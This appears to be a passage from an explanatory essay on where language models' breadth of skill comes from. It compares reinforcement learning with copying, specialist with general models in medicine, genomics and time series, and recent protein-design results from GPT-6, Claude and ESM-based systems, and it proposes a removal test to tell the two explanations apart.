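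The team also measured how far each kind of training had moved the model's internal outputs. For mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after copying. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed the ranking of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while copying had also changed many words irrelevant to the problem. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes better use of skills the model already has. On tests that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after copying. The average scores on those tests were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively, so the size of the shift can't explain why copying did so much damage there.

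"Trained only on mathematics" describes only the last stage of this experiment. That stage included no programming problems, and the model still gained 11 points in programming. But it must already have learned to program in pretraining, since it solved 30 per cent of the problems beforehand. The experiment can't show whether it learned from ordinary web pages or from code that the developers had chosen for the purpose.

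Developers can also train for adaptability. The Batch describes SEMI, a method by Osman Batur İnce and colleagues for connecting a language model to new kinds of data. Normally, each new kind needs its own connecting network and thousands to millions of examples paired with text. The team trained one connecting network on pictures, sound and video, then trained a second network to adjust the first to a new kind of data using a small set of examples. To give the second network more varied training data, they mathematically transformed the existing data to resemble new kinds.

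With 32 captioned astronomical images, SEMI scored over 215 on a measure of how well its captions matched those written by people, while the next best method scored 105. SEMI also worked with satellite images, motion sensors and diagrams of molecules, though a simpler method did better when given a few thousand examples of molecules. Developers trained SEMI to adapt broadly, but not for these particular applications. Its adaptability extended to kinds of data that had no dataset of their own in the main training.

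### Specialist models and general ones

If a general model's skill in a field depends mainly on data for that field, a model specialised in it should have an advantage. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialised clinical models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger general models given examples in the prompt, even when the specialised models were fine-tuned on limited labelled data. Pretraining on clinical text also let smaller models match or beat much larger ones trained on general text.

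Two years later, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. General models had improved by then, but the tests also differed. The earlier work tested models on difficult clinical text, such as hospital notes, which are mostly private and so rare on the web. Medical questions and answers are much more common there, so a general model can learn from them without anyone adding a medical dataset.

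The emergency-department researchers see a strong case for models tailored to the most valuable emergency tasks. They warn that a general model may fail to distinguish "abdominal pain with guarding", in which the abdominal muscles tense up, from "abdominal pain, non-specific", although the two mean very different things to a doctor.

Both studies used "specialised" for models that had at least some training on a whole field. Developers can also train a model on one task alone, with no pretraining, as the steel plant might have done. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, compared this approach with foundation models for genomics, satellite images and time series. They suspected that developers in these fields were mostly comparing their foundation models with one another and had neglected simpler methods.

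For genomics and satellite images, their pipeline, DASHA, worked as follows:

1. Start with two standard convolutional networks, which detect local patterns.
2. For each layer, search for the best filter width and the best spacing between the positions that the filter covers.
3. Search for good training settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Choose the better network on validation data and train it on the target task.

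On 18 genomics tasks, such as detecting DNA regions that regulate genes, this beat all the foundation models on average. The table shows some of the models, with scores up to 1. The average rank is a model's average place among all the models compared, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 | 3.69 |
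| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 | 4.69 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 | 3.81 |
| Standard Wide ResNet | 2 million | none | 0.694 | 6.83 |
| NT-1000G | 500 million | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 | 10.52 |

DASHA leads clearly in average score but only slightly in average rank. The variety of the pretraining data seems to have mattered more than the quantity. NT-Multispecies, which trained on DNA from many species, did much better than NT-1000G, a model of the same size that trained on about 118 times as much human DNA.

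For time series, such as records of electricity use, DASHA was not competitive, but an even simpler method was. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous p values:

x_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + … + a_p x_{t−p}

Xu and colleagues let their method use up to 512 previous values and fitted its weights on graphics processors. It matched or beat every open foundation model for time series on a standard set of tests, with at least 10,000 times fewer parameters and less data. An earlier comparison had found a related method weak, but had considered at most five previous values.

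The narrowest models did best in these comparisons, which cover models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show that general models are better than specialists. They show that pretraining on a large collection from one field doesn't automatically produce abilities that task-specific training can't match. The ImageNet and COCO comparisons had already shown something similar for images, but in language, BERT and its successors had easily beaten models trained on single tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the other fields had not yet had their "BERT moment".

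Developers of general language models still sometimes train a model for one field. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind, introduced in April 2026, specifically on common biology workflows, whereas large technology companies usually take a more generic approach to scientific models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general models GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in areas including protein understanding, experiment design and the use of scientific tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Training for biology therefore still added something that OpenAI's general models lacked at the time.

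### Proteins designed by GPT-6

Seven months later, OpenAI announced that its general GPT-6 models could design proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Specialised biology models have usually been used to design binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports evidence of binding for all five targets in a laboratory test.

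*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how GPT-6.2 and specialised models shared the work of designing proteins. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of the target proteins and designed shapes that might attach to them. For one target, it first proposed ways the two proteins could interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the shapes and selected candidates for testing. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

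The number of successes varied by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. Later tests would have to show whether the proteins bind only to the intended target, remain stable, have the desired effect and are safe.

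RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper. GPT-6.2's rate was lower, at 10.9 per cent, but the two are hard to compare because the experiments and their selection methods differed. OpenAI's experiment also used specialised models, so the 10.9 per cent is the success rate of a combined system in which the general model designed the shapes.

In a second laboratory experiment, the models redesigned the sequences of parts of antibodies and of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, 128 (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66 per cent) kept their ability to bind. These rates are much higher partly because the starting proteins already worked.

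In computer tests, an unreleased research model generally did best. On MotifBench, where models design a protein around a fixed fragment, 43.7 per cent of the research model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 was correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the specialist DiffDock-L. GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which specialised tools do well. OpenAI warns that memorisation may have affected some benchmark results.

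OpenAI calls the ability "intrinsic", meaning that the models can produce designs without calling a specialised biology model. They may still have trained on protein data. Their reasoning and code appear to combine mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, but this doesn't show how they acquired that knowledge. Ordinary pretraining could have supplied much of it, since the public web contains a great deal about proteins.

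OpenAI had also trained models specifically for this field. An earlier model, GPT-4b micro, learned from protein sequences and information about their evolution and function, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. GPT-Rosalind followed. Protein design would also suit reinforcement learning, because a structure-prediction program can grade designs automatically. The binding rates don't show whether GPT-6's training included material or practice of this kind. If it did, the model's skill is partly the result of deliberate training. Otherwise, protein design is one of the most impressive by-products of general training so far.

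Biohub trained a language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, expecting it to learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. This applies the breadth argument within one field. Its researchers then used a related system, ESMFold2, to design binders for five targets important in cancer and immunology, and completed the search in days.

Anthropic had its general model Claude design proteins by running existing specialised tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude chose which tools to install and how to use them. Outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Claude mainly planned the work and ran the software, while most of the detailed knowledge of protein shapes was in the tools. A headline about an AI that designs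 proteins could describe any of these systems, although each was trained differently.

### Two explanations of breadth

This evidence bears on a disagreement about why today's models can do so much. One view is that their range of abilities comes from pretraining, and that later work aimed at particular uses mostly makes those abilities reliable and easy to use. The other is that this range is increasingly the sum of many targeted efforts, each covering a limited area.

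The way reinforcement learning works favours the first view, because the method needs successes to reward and so the model must already succeed occasionally. The mathematics experiment also favours it, since practice at mathematics should not have raised programming scores by 11 points if each effort improved only its own area. The earlier practice experiments on MMLU favour it too.

The second view explains why laboratories still put so much work into training for particular uses. If pretraining had already supplied nearly everything, Ng's researchers would not need large new datasets for niches in finance, and OpenAI would have had less reason to train GPT-Rosalind. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, breadth in other subjects did not make up for the loss. The damage from copying mathematical solutions also shows that training in one area can harm others, so developers may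 need further data just to preserve what the model could do before.

The Decoder also quotes the Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt, who thinks recent models are becoming more specialised. In his view, programming and advanced mathematics keep improving because they offer clear rewards, while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He regards the apparent generality of earlier models as a side effect of broad training text. Hunt is only about 40 per cent confident in this account. Uneven improvement would be consistent with developers teaching separate skills, but also with pretraining supplying many skills and reinforcement learning being able to strengthen only those that a program can grade.

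Ng combines parts of both views. He expects progress to stay rapid through piecemeal work and the "limited degree" to which models generalise. He adds that people generalise to a far wider range of tasks than models do, after far less text and practice, and that nobody yet fully understands why.

A removal test on the later stages of training would distinguish the two views much better. Suppose a laboratory has 200 practice environments, ten of which involve spreadsheets. It could train one copy of a model on all 200 and another on the 190 without spreadsheets, then test both on new spreadsheet tasks. If the second copy does almost as well as the first, the skill came mainly from pretraining and the other environments. If it does no better than it did before this stage, the skill required training on spreadsheets. The laboratory would also need a third copy with a little practice in the test's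 format, to avoid mistaking poorly formatted answers for an inability to do the task. The test would take far less computation than repeating pretraining, because all the copies start from the same pretrained model.

Outsiders can't run such a test on most commercial models, or even learn which environments the developers used. According to The Batch, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.2's training data or methods, beyond mentioning improvements "across the board, including in pretraining". GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, while GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 per cent at a lower reasoning setting. The gain could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar puzzles or the higher reasoning setting, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the training data.

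Outsiders can run the test on open models such as OLMo 2, but the results might not hold for the largest commercial models. The larger of the two retrained versions of PaLM depended much less on translations in its data than the smaller one did. If other skills follow the same pattern, tests on smaller models will overstate how much the largest ones depend on data chosen with a use in view.
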